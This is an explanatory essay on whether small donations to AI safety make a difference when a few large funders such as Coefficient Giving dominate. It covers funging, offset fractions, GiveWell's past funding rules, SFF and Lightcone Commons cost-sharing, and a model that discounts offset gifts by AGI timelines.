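# Do small donations to AI safety make a difference when a few large funders dominate?

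## Who funds AI safety, and what does it mean for a donation to make a difference?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. People in the field study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, test new models for dangerous abilities, work on laws and standards, and train newcomers. Companies and governments fund some of this work, and philanthropy funds much of the rest. Philanthropic funding grew from around $9 million across all donors in 2017 to more than $400 million from a single funder in 2025, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

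That funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Someone with $500 or $50,000 to give therefore enters a field where full-time professionals with far more money already look for good projects to fund. Whether the smaller gift changes anything depends on what those professionals would have done without it.

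### Counterfactual value

The counterfactual value of a donation is the difference between what happens if the donor gives and what would happen otherwise.

Suppose a small research group needs $10,000 more to rent computing power for an experiment, and a foundation has already decided to cover whatever the group still lacks at the end of the year. If a donor sends $10,000, the foundation gives $10,000 less, and the experiment goes ahead as it would have anyway. But if nobody else would fund the experiment, it happens only because of the donation, whose counterfactual value is then whatever the experiment is worth.

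The group is equally good in both cases, so a donor cannot use its quality alone to judge whether a gift would make a difference. A charity's results per dollar measure what its whole budget achieved, but the donor needs to know how much one more gift would add to that budget.

The gift in the first case isn't necessarily wasted either. The foundation still has $10,000 that it would otherwise have spent, and it can spend that money on something else, this year or much later. Donors call it "funging" when a large funder gives less to an organization because someone else gave to it. Funging can also be partial. If the foundation cuts its grant by only $4,000, the group ends up $6,000 better off, and the value of the gift comes from what the group does with the extra $6,000 plus what the foundation does with the $4,000 it kept. The donor's alternative matters too. If they would otherwise have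 given the money to another good group, the gift adds only the difference in value between the two.

A donation's effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if the donor had kept the money. Any estimate depends on predicting other funders' decisions, which can change within months. In March 2026 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that by September it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, nearly three times the 2025 figure, and had committed $352 million in August alone. A donor who was sure in the spring that a particular group would lack funding could easily have been wrong by the autumn.

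### The main funders at the end of 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, lists thirteen funders and their yearly giving. Manifund, a website where people post projects and anyone can fund them, is one of the thirteen. The totals below are sums of the bulletin's figures.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser and grantmaker, mainly for Good Ventures | $409M | about $1B |
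| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M (estimate) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M (earlier target) |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments | $30M | up to $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | British nonprofit that pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | $100M (target) |
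| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 also for Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several funders, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M (first round) |
| Six smaller funders | Manifund, BlueDot Impact and others | about $32M | about $93M |
| **Total** | | **about $566M** | **about $1.85B** |

Manifund calls its numbers a rough summary and often best guesses. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is one of the firmer ones because it is the sum of two public lists of grants: $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, which also supports work outside AI. Coefficient's own count is lower, at $351 million, because it covers only technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people).

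Most of the figures in the 2026 column are forecasts, and some have weak support. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also includes biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants, so the $250 million is Manifund's extrapolation. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its interests, including animal welfare.

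Groups will not spend all of Coefficient's billion dollars in 2026, because the figure is a total of commitments and several of the largest cover more than one year. These include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory.

The rows also overlap, so some money is counted more than once. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. When Lightcone Commons launched, he had also tentatively put up about $5 million for its first round, which Tallinn is also funding. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants. Manifund judges that the double counting does not change the big picture, which seems right for the total. It matters more when counting independent sources of money, because a group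 with grants from both Coefficient and SFF may be getting both from the same couple.

### How much comes from the largest funder

By these figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026. The real fall is probably smaller. The 2025 figures don't include Astralis, which raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If all of that fell in 2025, Coefficient's share that year would be 69%. For 2026, most of the uncertain forecasts are for other funders. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62%. If the money Moskovitz is giving through SFF and Lightcone Commons were added to Coefficient's $1 billion, the share would be about 56% instead of 54%.

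These numbers fit an earlier estimate by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. In late 2024, his *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding. The two do not match exactly, because his estimate covers Good Ventures while the table covers everything Coefficient directs. The field has roughly tripled in a year, but one source very likely still provides more than half of the money.

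Coefficient also influences funding outside its own row. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that Coefficient expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026, and more from dozens of other funders it advises, some of whom have billions to give. Its staff's opinion of an organization can therefore affect grants from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

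For an individual donor, though, the field-wide average of 54% is a poor guide because funding differs widely between organizations. Todd noted that those able to take money from Good Ventures often get 80% of their funding from one donor, while others get nothing from it.

### Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, the oldest of these three organizations, in 2007 to find charities that do the most good per dollar. It has concentrated on health in poor countries. Moskovitz and Tuna started Good Ventures, a foundation with no staff, in 2011. Tuna explains in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that instead of hiring a team, the couple set up a separate project with GiveWell to research and recommend grants. That project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, became an independent organization in June 2017 and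 is now Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the organization worked primarily as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures for most of its history. It has since turned its programs into funds that other donors can join. Donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that it directed across all causes in 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away so far still comes from the fortune of the couple behind Good Ventures.

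GiveWell and Coefficient now have separate staff, finances and governing bodies, but they remain close. Tuna chairs Coefficient and sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, sits on Coefficient's. GiveWell (2017, last revised December 2025) says that Coefficient and Good Ventures limit their support for its operations to 20% of its operating expenses. The cap does not cover their grants to the charities GiveWell recommends. Otis Reid (2026) announced new funding on November 30, 2026, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. It brings the total from Coefficient and Good Ventures to $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028.

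Good Ventures supplies the money, Coefficient advises on nearly all of it, and GiveWell picks the recipients for a large part of the health portion. This matters for AI safety because much of the public argument about how a very large donor should respond to small ones developed around GiveWell's charities, with Good Ventures as the large donor. Applying that argument to AI safety is an inference, because although the money comes from the same fortune, different people choose the grants, and AI research groups produce nothing as easy to count as malaria nets delivered.

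### Who small donors are

Small donors to AI safety range from a student who gives $100 a year to a well-paid engineer who gives a few hundred thousand dollars. Both give little compared with Coefficient, whose commitments in August 2026 averaged more than $11 million a day. But some grants are small enough that many people with an ordinary salary could fund one. BlueDot Impact's "rapid grants" for individuals and small projects, for example, had averaged about $3,000 by November 2026.

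Most of these donors cannot get help from the organizations that know the field best. Coefficient Giving offers free research and advice to donors who give "at scale", according to its page *Partner With Us*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reports Berger as saying that there was no firm minimum but that the focus would be on major donors. Coefficient Giving invites donors who give over $250,000 a year to get in touch in its appeal for more AI safety funders. Longview seeks to advise donors who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to those giving more than $100,000. Lightcone Commons has no strict minimum but asks that a new funder see a real chance of giving $50,000 or more in the coming round.

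The reason is probably limited staff time. Coefficient Giving says this is the main limit on its work, and Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $600,000 a week. A week spent advising someone with $10,000 would therefore do less for the field than a week of grantmaking, even if it helped the donor.

The minimums keep small donors from getting private information as well as advice. Muehlhauser lists access to private information about grantees among the advantages of working at Coefficient. Estimating a donation's counterfactual value requires such information, including whether a group has a grant on the way or whether a funder has considered it and declined. Someone with $5,000 has to guess. Anyone can still give directly to an organization, back a project or a grantmaker on Manifund, or give to the Transformative AI Fund, which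 replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

### How a small gift could matter

Coefficient Giving thinks that other donors can correct its blind spots and very likely have valuable gaps to fill. They can do so most directly by paying for good work that no one else will fund. A large funder may have misjudged the work or stopped funding the area, as Good Ventures did with several kinds of AI safety work in 2024. Individuals may give to political campaigns, but US law bars foundations from doing so. Some projects are too small or too new for a busy grantmaker to notice.

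If a large funder would have paid anyway, a donation leaves that funder with more money, and its value depends on how well the funder uses the extra. That depends partly on how much other money is coming. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. A donation can also attract other people's donations, which is the aim of matching offers, or drive them away. It can make an organization less dependent on one source. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want this and aim to limit the share of their funding that comes from Good Ventures. Donors who each have too little money to justify weeks of research can pool it and let a lottery pick one of them to decide where all of it goes.

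## When does a large funder give less because a small donor gave?

Funging begins when two donors want to pay for the same thing. Holden Karnofsky described the problem in 2014, in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, with two imaginary donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to give a charity the full amount it can use. If Alice learns that Bob plans to pay, she can give nothing and spend her money on her second choice, and Bob can do the same if he learns of her plans. Each therefore has a reason to keep quiet and wait. Karnofsky preferred that both be honest and each pay half.

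The dilemma arises because Alice and Bob have different second choices. Michelle Hutchinson pointed out in a comment on the post that if they had similar values, one could pay the whole sum and the other could fund the next best thing they found together, and it wouldn't matter who paid for which.

In a real case that year, a donor privately told GiveWell's staff that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that supports treatment for parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI could use at most $6.3 million well, while the donor would have put the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell counted the donor's million towards the $6.3 million, it would steer $1 million less to SCI from the people who follow its advice. SCI would then end up with $6.3 million, the same as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had not told GiveWell until the end of the season, SCI would have ended up with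 $7.3 million.

GiveWell and the donor agreed on a target of $6.8 million. On those projections, a gift of $1 million left SCI $500,000 better off, so the offset fraction (the share of a gift that lower giving from others cancels) was one half. There was no obvious reason to choose one half, and a reader, David Barry, suggested giving more weight to whichever side was moving more money. His preferred calculation left SCI with only about $220,000 extra.

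Timing matters as much as honesty, because whoever gives last can offset other donors' choices. Good Ventures expected to give slightly more to GiveWell's top charities in 2014 than all individual donors combined. Most individuals give in December. If Good Ventures had waited until January, it could have topped up each charity to exactly the total GiveWell wanted, and an individual's choice of one charity over another would have made no difference. Instead, it announced its grants before the giving season began.

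A large funder can offset a small donor's gift only if three things are true. It must be willing to fund the group. It must consider the group's total funding when deciding how much to give, rather than give a set amount. And it must learn about the gift, or see a smaller gap in the group's budget, while it can still change its grant.

Even a gift of $1,000 can lower the amount a large funder is expected to give. GiveWell said that Good Ventures usually gave round numbers, so one year's individual gifts had only a loose effect on the next year's grants. But rounding alone does not lower the average offset. Suppose a foundation calculates a group's exact funding gap and rounds its grant to the nearest $100,000. A $10,000 gift will leave the grant unchanged about nine times in ten and reduce it by $100,000 the tenth time, so the expected reduction is still $10,000. The offset is smaller only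 if the foundation doesn't calculate gaps that closely, which is often true.

### Three rules for a large funder

In 2015 Good Ventures could have given GiveWell's top charities anything from nothing to more than $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three ways of choosing the amount. Good Ventures could wait to see what individuals gave and then fill the remaining gap, which GiveWell called "funging". It could match individual gifts dollar for dollar. Or it could pay a set share of each gap regardless of what others gave, which GiveWell called "splitting" and is called fixed-share funding here.

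Suppose a charity has a $2 million funding gap and someone is deciding whether to give it $10,000. To keep the sums simple, assume the only other donor is the large funder.

| Rule | Large funder pays without the gift | Large funder pays with the gift | Charity's gain from the gift | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever remains | $2,000,000 | $1,990,000 | $0 | 1 |
| Match dollar for dollar | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | −1 |
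| Pay a fixed 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | 0 |

A negative offset fraction means the large funder gives more because the small donor gave. Matching looks best for the donor, but in this example it leaves the charity with only $20,000 of the $2 million it needs, because the large funder has tied its giving to what individuals give. If the large funder fills the gap instead, the charity gets all the money it needs, but the donor has no reason to contribute. Fixed-share funding preserves the donor's incentive but leaves almost half the gap open unless more donors contribute.

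GiveWell was mainly worried about what would happen over several years if Good Ventures filled every gap. GiveWell would have had to stop recommending its best charities to individuals, and it expected individuals to give those charities tens of millions of dollars that season and much more later. If it had kept recommending them, most individuals probably wouldn't have noticed that their gifts were only saving Good Ventures money, but GiveWell did not want its advice to appeal only to people who misunderstood it.

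GiveWell chose fixed-share funding, with an exception for the gaps it thought someone had to fund. Good Ventures would cover these in full, because filling them mattered more than other donors' incentives. They came to $24.9 million, while 50% of a wider set of gaps that also suited individual donors came to about $44.4 million. GiveWell recommended the larger total and applied the money to the gaps in order of priority. An individual's $10,000 still raised a charity's income by $10,000 that season, but it paid for a lower-priority need because Good Ventures had already covered the most urgent ones.

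The rule lasted one year, and since 2016 Good Ventures has set a budget for GiveWell's charities that does not depend on the size of their funding gaps. When an individual gives to one of these charities, Good Ventures' total may stay the same while GiveWell moves some of it to a different charity. The charity the donor chose could then end up with no more than it would have had without the gift, while GiveWell's charities as a group gain the full amount.

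### What a partly offset gift is worth

In the formula below, the freed dollar is the money that the large funder keeps:

*value of a gift = (1 − offset fraction) × value at the organization + offset fraction × value of the freed dollar*

Both values on the right side of the formula are for the full amount of the gift. Suppose $10,000 would do 10 units of good at one research group, and the large funder would do 6 units of good with an extra $10,000 of its own. If the funder doesn't change its grant to the group, a $10,000 gift is worth 10 units. If the funder cuts its grant by $4,000, the gift is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6, or 8.4 units. If it cuts its grant by the full $10,000, the gift is worth 6 units. The formula also works for matching, where the offset fraction is −1 and the gift is worth 2 × 10 − 6, or 14 units. The 6 is subtracted because the funder would otherwise have spent the matching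 money on something else.

This can change which group a donor should choose. Suppose a second group would do only 8 units of good with $10,000, but the large funder has refused to support it, so it has no grant there to cut. The first group is still the better choice unless the large funder would cancel more than half of the donor's gift by giving that group less.

The loss from funging is the offset fraction multiplied by the difference in value between a dollar at the group and a dollar the large funder frees up. If the two would do equal good, nothing is lost, so a donor needs a view about how the large funder will spend the freed money. The difference also depends on the donor's own values. In a comment that Ben Hoffman quotes in *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, Karnofsky called it "a major problem" if individuals were effectively supporting everything in Good Ventures'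 portfolio. Many of the donors he had spoken to were uncomfortable with some of its grants. Someone who gives to buy malaria nets may not want to free up money for AI research, or vice versa.

### Gaps that carry over to the next year

Fixed-share funding has an offset of zero only if one year's funding gap doesn't affect the next year's. Carl Shulman, a researcher who did some consulting for GiveWell, objected in 2016 that it often does. If a charity still needs the money it failed to raise, the unfilled part of this year's gap is added to next year's, and the large funder pays its share of that too.

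With the same $2 million gap, the large funder pays $1 million this year, leaving $1 million. If nobody else gives, it pays half of the remainder next year, which is $500,000. If someone gives $10,000 this year, only $990,000 remains, so the funder pays $495,000 and saves $5,000. Its savings then halve each year, to $2,500 and then $1,250. After three years of savings, the charity has only $1,250 more than it would have had without the gift. Over enough years, the savings add up to the whole $10,000.

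Shulman also gave an extreme version in which a funder recalculates a charity's funding gap every day and pays half of what remains. If the gap is $1 billion at the start of December, less than a dollar is left by the end of the month, so a gift at the start of the month makes almost no difference to the charity's total.

The result changes if some needs disappear before anyone can meet them. Suppose a fraction *x* of the leftover gap vanishes each year, and the large funder pays half of what is left. The share of a small gift that adds to total funding in the long run is then 2*x* / (1 + *x*). For a $100 gift, that is about $18 if 10% of the leftover gap vanishes each year, $40 if 25% does, and about $67 if 50% does.

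The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the funder keeps recalculating its share from whatever is left over. GiveWell had conceded a milder version of the point in 2014, when it wrote that that year's gifts might lower its later estimates of what a charity needed. It considered this acceptable over long periods and thought the link was weak because circumstances changed so much from year to year. Shulman suggested that the large funder could avoid the problem by paying half of only the new needs each year. Good Ventures then dropped the rule after a single season, so nobody found out how much of a small donor's gift would have been offset by smaller grants from the large funder.

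Nobody has estimated how quickly unmet funding needs disappear in AI safety, but it is probably faster than in malaria prevention. A research group may want more computing power for years, but a researcher who can't get a salary takes another job, and a government consultation closes on a fixed date. A later grant can't replace money that arrives in time to pay the salary or fund a response to the consultation. A gift can also increase the need for future funding. If a young group uses it to hire someone and does good work, it will need more money next year, and a large funder may decide to provide it.

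### The dispute over partial funding

Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objected to fixed-share funding. He found it strange that Good Ventures, a foundation planning to give away around $10 billion, would follow GiveWell's advice to leave GiveWell's best charities short of money. He argued that Good Ventures should fund these charities fully unless it expected its last dollar (the least valuable one it would ever spend) to do more good than they would, in which case he saw no reason for it to fund them at all.

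A third possibility was that Good Ventures was protecting its bargaining position. If it promised to fill every funding gap, individuals could move their money to their own second choices, and Good Ventures would use up its fortune on the causes everyone agreed on. Hoffman compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best if both cooperate but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. He thought Good Ventures was refusing to cooperate before anyone had taken advantage of it. It could have fully funded the charities, asked past donors how they would respond, and changed course if they left.

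Hoffman also thought that 50% was much too low. He estimated that Good Ventures could afford to give about $500 million a year, while other donors had given about $40 million through GiveWell in 2015, which would make Good Ventures' fair share about 93%. He expected the share to be lower in a more ordinary year, but still well above 80%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is everything Good Ventures could give to any cause and the second is what other donors actually gave to these charities.

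In the comments on *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Karnofsky denied that the policy was adversarial. GiveWell could negotiate shares with another foundation but not with thousands of individuals, so it had tried to guess what they would have agreed to. He expected individual giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything. A share based only on what people gave now would have rewarded them for giving less. He thought half was within the range that would be fair in the long run, and so obviously arbitrary that nobody could suspect GiveWell of having fitted it to a forecast.

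Hoffman had also called the policy misleading because it implied that money for these charities was scarce, when a single foundation could have fully funded them. Karnofsky replied that GiveWell had published its reasons, and that most donors were close to right in believing that a charity would deliver more bed nets if they gave than if they didn't. That is a good answer for one season, but it is weaker if Shulman was right about carryover, because Good Ventures might then have paid for many of the same nets later.

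The main disagreement was about what individuals would do if they knew Good Ventures would fill the gap. Karnofsky wrote that full funding would have made Good Ventures' dollars do slightly more good and other donors' dollars do less, and he guessed that the loss would outweigh the gain. He also feared that full funding would be hard to undo, and that donors would learn to leave any cause Good Ventures entered. He said staff had a good sense of where most of the individuals' money would have gone, but neither he nor Hoffman gave figures. Economists have studied whether large grants drive other donors away, but not among GiveWell's donors.

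One of Hoffman's smaller points may matter more for AI safety than the argument about shares. He thought that large funders crowd out other donors' attention more than their money, and he knew of several cases in which people were reluctant to investigate an opportunity because they worried about interfering with Open Philanthropy. Those few cases are thin evidence, but a donor who relies on a billion-dollar funder to find every opportunity could miss the groups where a gift would not be offset.

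### What AI safety funders do

The fixed-share rule never applied to AI safety. Outside GiveWell's top charities, Open Philanthropy generally filled the gaps it considered important, although it often avoided providing too much of a group's budget and sometimes had a soft limit on its spending in a cause. For a group it liked, its approach was closer to the first rule in the table than to the third.

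Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, wrote that Open Philanthropy did not want to make a habit of fully closing the funding gap of every strong opportunity, or to get a reputation for doing so. Fixed shares remained its default for the most difficult cases of coordination with other donors. This statement covered its giving in general, including AI, but it is ten years old. Karnofsky said at the time that he had not yet seen many opportunities to fund work on AI risk, and he left the organization in 2024. The statement therefore can't be taken as a description of how Coefficient Giving decides on a billion dollars of AI safety commitments in 2026.

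The most direct statement about AI safety comes from Trevor Levin, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team. Levin (2024), in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, rejected what he called a semi-popular belief that gifts in this area "merely 'funge' with major donors". He listed four kinds of work for which individual gifts could make a real difference:

- groups that would be less effective, or less independent, with most of their money from a major funder
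- projects that major funders can't find, assess or pay quickly enough
- work where the law limits the size of donations, such as political campaigns
- areas that major funders have decided not to support

In three of the four cases, the large funder would not have paid, or would have paid too late, so it has little funding to withdraw when a small donor gives, and the offset fraction is close to zero. In the first case, the large funder might be willing to pay, but its money would do less good there than someone else's. The list leaves out established groups that Coefficient likes and can easily fund, where funging is most likely.

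Levin was giving his own view, not Open Philanthropy's, and said that several senior colleagues had argued with him about it. He did seem to act on that view. He was saving for a larger donation because he kept coming across very good work that Open Philanthropy and other funders couldn't support, or couldn't support fast enough.

He also recommended Epoch to small donors, but its position soon changed when Coefficient made its $68 million commitment. A fixed commitment probably lowers the offset while it lasts, because the amount no longer depends on what others give. But it may only delay the offset until renewal, when the funder looks at the group's reserves.

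If a funder limits its share of a group's budget, a small donation can lead it to give more rather than less. A funder that will supply at most half of the budget, but would otherwise give more, can add $10,000 when other donors give $10,000. Under the 20% cap on Coefficient's and Good Ventures' support for GiveWell's operations, $10,000 from other donors makes room for $2,500. Coefficient does not appear to have published a cap for AI safety groups, and Benjamin Todd's observation that some of them get 80% of their money from one donor suggests that any general limit is high. Some groups set their own limits on a funder's share, and the same arithmetic applies.

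A shortage of staff probably reduces funging as well. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually sit in an account for another year. A team this short of time is unlikely to recalculate every group's gap after each small gift. When it does cut a grant, the freed money may also go unspent for a while.

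### How SFF and Lightcone Commons share costs

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a more formal method, the "S-Process", in which evaluators called recommenders estimate how valuable each further dollar would be to every applicant. In a round funded by Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, an algorithm let the recommenders take turns allocating money according to these estimates (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). An extra dollar is usually worth less to a group that already has plenty. A recommender who knows that an applicant has raised money elsewhere should therefore recommend less for it, which is funging even though nobody has adopted it as a policy.

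Tallinn was the only funder in the 2025 round, so he had no one to split costs with. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the round was expected to produce $10–20 million in grants and ended with $34.33 million. When the total is this flexible, money Tallinn saves on one group doesn't have to go to another applicant in the same round, and he may keep it for later. About $9.7 million of the total was pledged to match outside donations, so an outside gift to a group with such a pledge brings in more of Tallinn's money until the pledge runs out.

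Funders on Lightcone Commons each list what they want to support in order of priority, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets (Oliver Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). If one funder wants a project to have $100,000 and another wants it to have $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

The largest and smallest budgets on the tentative list for the first round were $10 million and about $100,000. Suppose two funders with those budgets both want a project to receive $101,000. The larger one pays $100,000 and the smaller one pays $1,000. Without the smaller funder, the larger one would have paid the full $101,000, so the $1,000 adds nothing to this project. But the smaller funder still has $99,000 for the rest of its list, including projects that nobody else wants to fund. If the larger funder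 instead filled whatever gap remained, the smaller one could spend its whole budget on the project and the only effect would be to leave the larger one with more money.

Tallinn made his $10 million for the round conditional on another $10 million from other funders. Their donations could therefore have helped release his money, but the tentative list already included more than $14 million from them, so one more small contribution would not have determined whether the condition was met. Few small donors can take part in any case, because the platform has a $50,000 guideline for new funders.

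One feature of the platform is designed to offset a gift completely. Funders can give trusted individuals a budget for quick grants between rounds. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to the project in the next round goes back into that person's budget. The project ends up with the same total, but it gets the money sooner and keeps it even if it gets nothing in the round. A small donor who pays for a project's first two months while it waits for a decision can protect it in the same way, but won't be paid back.

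Nobody appears to have measured the offset fraction for gifts to AI safety. Measuring it would require knowing what each large funder planned to give a group before the gift arrived, and funders rarely publish plans they later changed. The fraction is probably close to 1 for a group whose remaining needs Coefficient has already agreed to meet, and close to 0 for one it has firmly decided not to fund. Many established groups are somewhere in between, and any figure for them is a guess.

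## If a large funder saves a dollar, what is that dollar worth?

The value of a fully offset gift depends on what the large funder eventually does with the money it saves.

### The last-dollar argument

Suppose a funder ranks every grant it could ever make, now and in later years, by how much good each would do per dollar, then funds them from the top down until its money runs out. Its last dollar goes to the least valuable grant it makes. That grant sets its funding bar, and it turns down anything worse. If a donor saves this funder $10,000, the funder can make another $10,000 of grants near the bar, because it was already going to fund the better ones. A fully offset gift therefore does about as much good per dollar as the funder's least valuable grant.

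A dollar that a large funder saves can still do a lot of good. In 2021 Benjamin Todd illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on a problem does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100, and the next $100 billion does 10. Donors with $10 billion between them will average 190 units per dollar, but one more dollar will do 100. If someone else then adds another $10 billion, one more dollar will do only 10. The value of a saved dollar therefore depends on how much all funders will spend on the problem over the years, including money that nobody has given yet.

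Coefficient doesn't appear to have published a bar for AI safety, but it has published one for global health. In July 2026 it raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says that it was also halving its global health bar, from about 2,000 to about 1,000. At the new level, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health program now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for $100, whereas the old bar implied $50.

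Coefficient estimated that its new bar was roughly 4.5 on the scale GiveWell uses, while GiveWell's own bar had fallen from 8 to 6 earlier in the year. These figures allow a rough estimate of the value lost to funging. If a donor funded a program right at GiveWell's bar and Coefficient reduced its own funding for that program by the same amount, a donation worth 6 would free money worth 4.5, a loss of a quarter. Coefficient hoped its larger commitment would bring the two bars together, which would eliminate the loss.

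### Todd and the "red team" reply

Todd had used his numbers to defend a broader claim. At the time, donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, had committed about $46 billion to their causes. Some small donors had concluded that nothing was left for them to fund.

His main example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which had just received $11 million from Open Philanthropy. If someone gave the center another $1,000 and Open Philanthropy didn't react, the gift would do about as much good as the last $1,000 of the large grant. If Open Philanthropy instead gave the center $1,000 less next time, it could spend that money on something else. Todd thought the two results were about equally good, because a careful funder stops adding to a grant when the next dollar would do more elsewhere.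 On this view, the offset fraction would hardly matter, and a small donor could roughly match Open Philanthropy's results at the margin by copying its grants.

A critic replied with a "red team" post, a deliberate attempt to find the weaknesses in an argument, and questioned whether Open Philanthropy would ever spend the money it saved. If it gave away a fixed amount each year, it would, and Todd was right. But if it funded everything above a fixed bar, it was already paying for every project it considered good enough, and the savings would go unspent. They would also go unspent if it funded every good project its staff had time to assess, because more money would not produce more grants. The critic found this last possibility the most plausible, and cited Todd's own estimate that the movement was spending only about 1% of its capital a year. If the savings went unspent for either reason,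 someone who gave to a group Open Philanthropy supported was in effect giving money to Dustin Moskovitz.

Todd replied that when more money arrives, a funder that means to spend everything has to lower its bar and accept slightly less valuable grants, although the change may take several years. He expected Moskovitz to give away almost all his money even if the best remaining option was to send cash to very poor people. A reader suggested reconciling the two views by treating a fully offset gift as money saved to donate later, which Open Philanthropy looks after in the meantime. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, also thought both sides could be right, since some careers might have become more valuable compared with donating while the movement still needed more funding.

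Events since then support Todd's main point. Coefficient now commits more to AI safety in a year than it once gave to all its causes, and it lowered its global health bar mainly because it expected more money in the future, from Good Ventures and others. Todd had said a large funder would behave this way. But Coefficient was responding to billions of dollars, and nobody could observe whether a $1,000 gift moves a bar by a tiny amount. The critic was also right that freed money can go unspent for a long time, since a funder short of grantmakers may hold it for a year or more.

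Delay does little harm in many causes, but another reader objected in 2021 that waiting for better opportunities to reduce the risks of advanced AI made no sense when the AI might arrive first.

### Money that is never spent

*Calculating how much small donors funge* turns this worry into a simple model. It concerns the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The model rests on four assumptions:

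- The large funder will make sure that a group is fully funded this year, so it saves the whole of any gift to that group.
- It will spend what it saves only on opportunities that are equally good, and these stay available every year.
- It spends the same amount each year, a fraction *f* of the capital it has now.
- Whatever it hasn't spent when AGI arrives is useless.

If AGI arrives in *t* years, the funder will by then have spent a fraction *f* × *t* of its capital, or all of it if that comes to more than 1. So:

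*value of a fully offset gift = min(f × t, 1) × value of the same gift if nobody offset it*

A funder that spends 8% of its starting capital a year would take twelve and a half years to run out. If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, two years from now, the funder will have spent 16% of its money, and a $10,000 gift that it fully offset will have done only as much good as $1,600. If AGI arrives at the end of 2034, the gift will have done as much as $6,400. The result depends heavily on how fast the funder spends:

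| Share of capital spent each year | Share of the gift's value that survives if AGI arrives at the end of 2028 | If it arrives at the end of 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 32% |
| 8% | 16% | 64% |
| 20% | 40% | 100% |

The original post applied the model to Open Philanthropy's global health spending. It put the historic spending rate at around 2–5% a year, while Open Philanthropy had said in July 2022 that 8–10% would be best for programs like GiveWell's. The post combined a range of spending rates with forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus, which then gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039. On those forecasts, a gift to one of GiveWell's top charities was worth about 55% of its face value. If the chance of AGI were instead 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2030, the gift would be worth about 35%.

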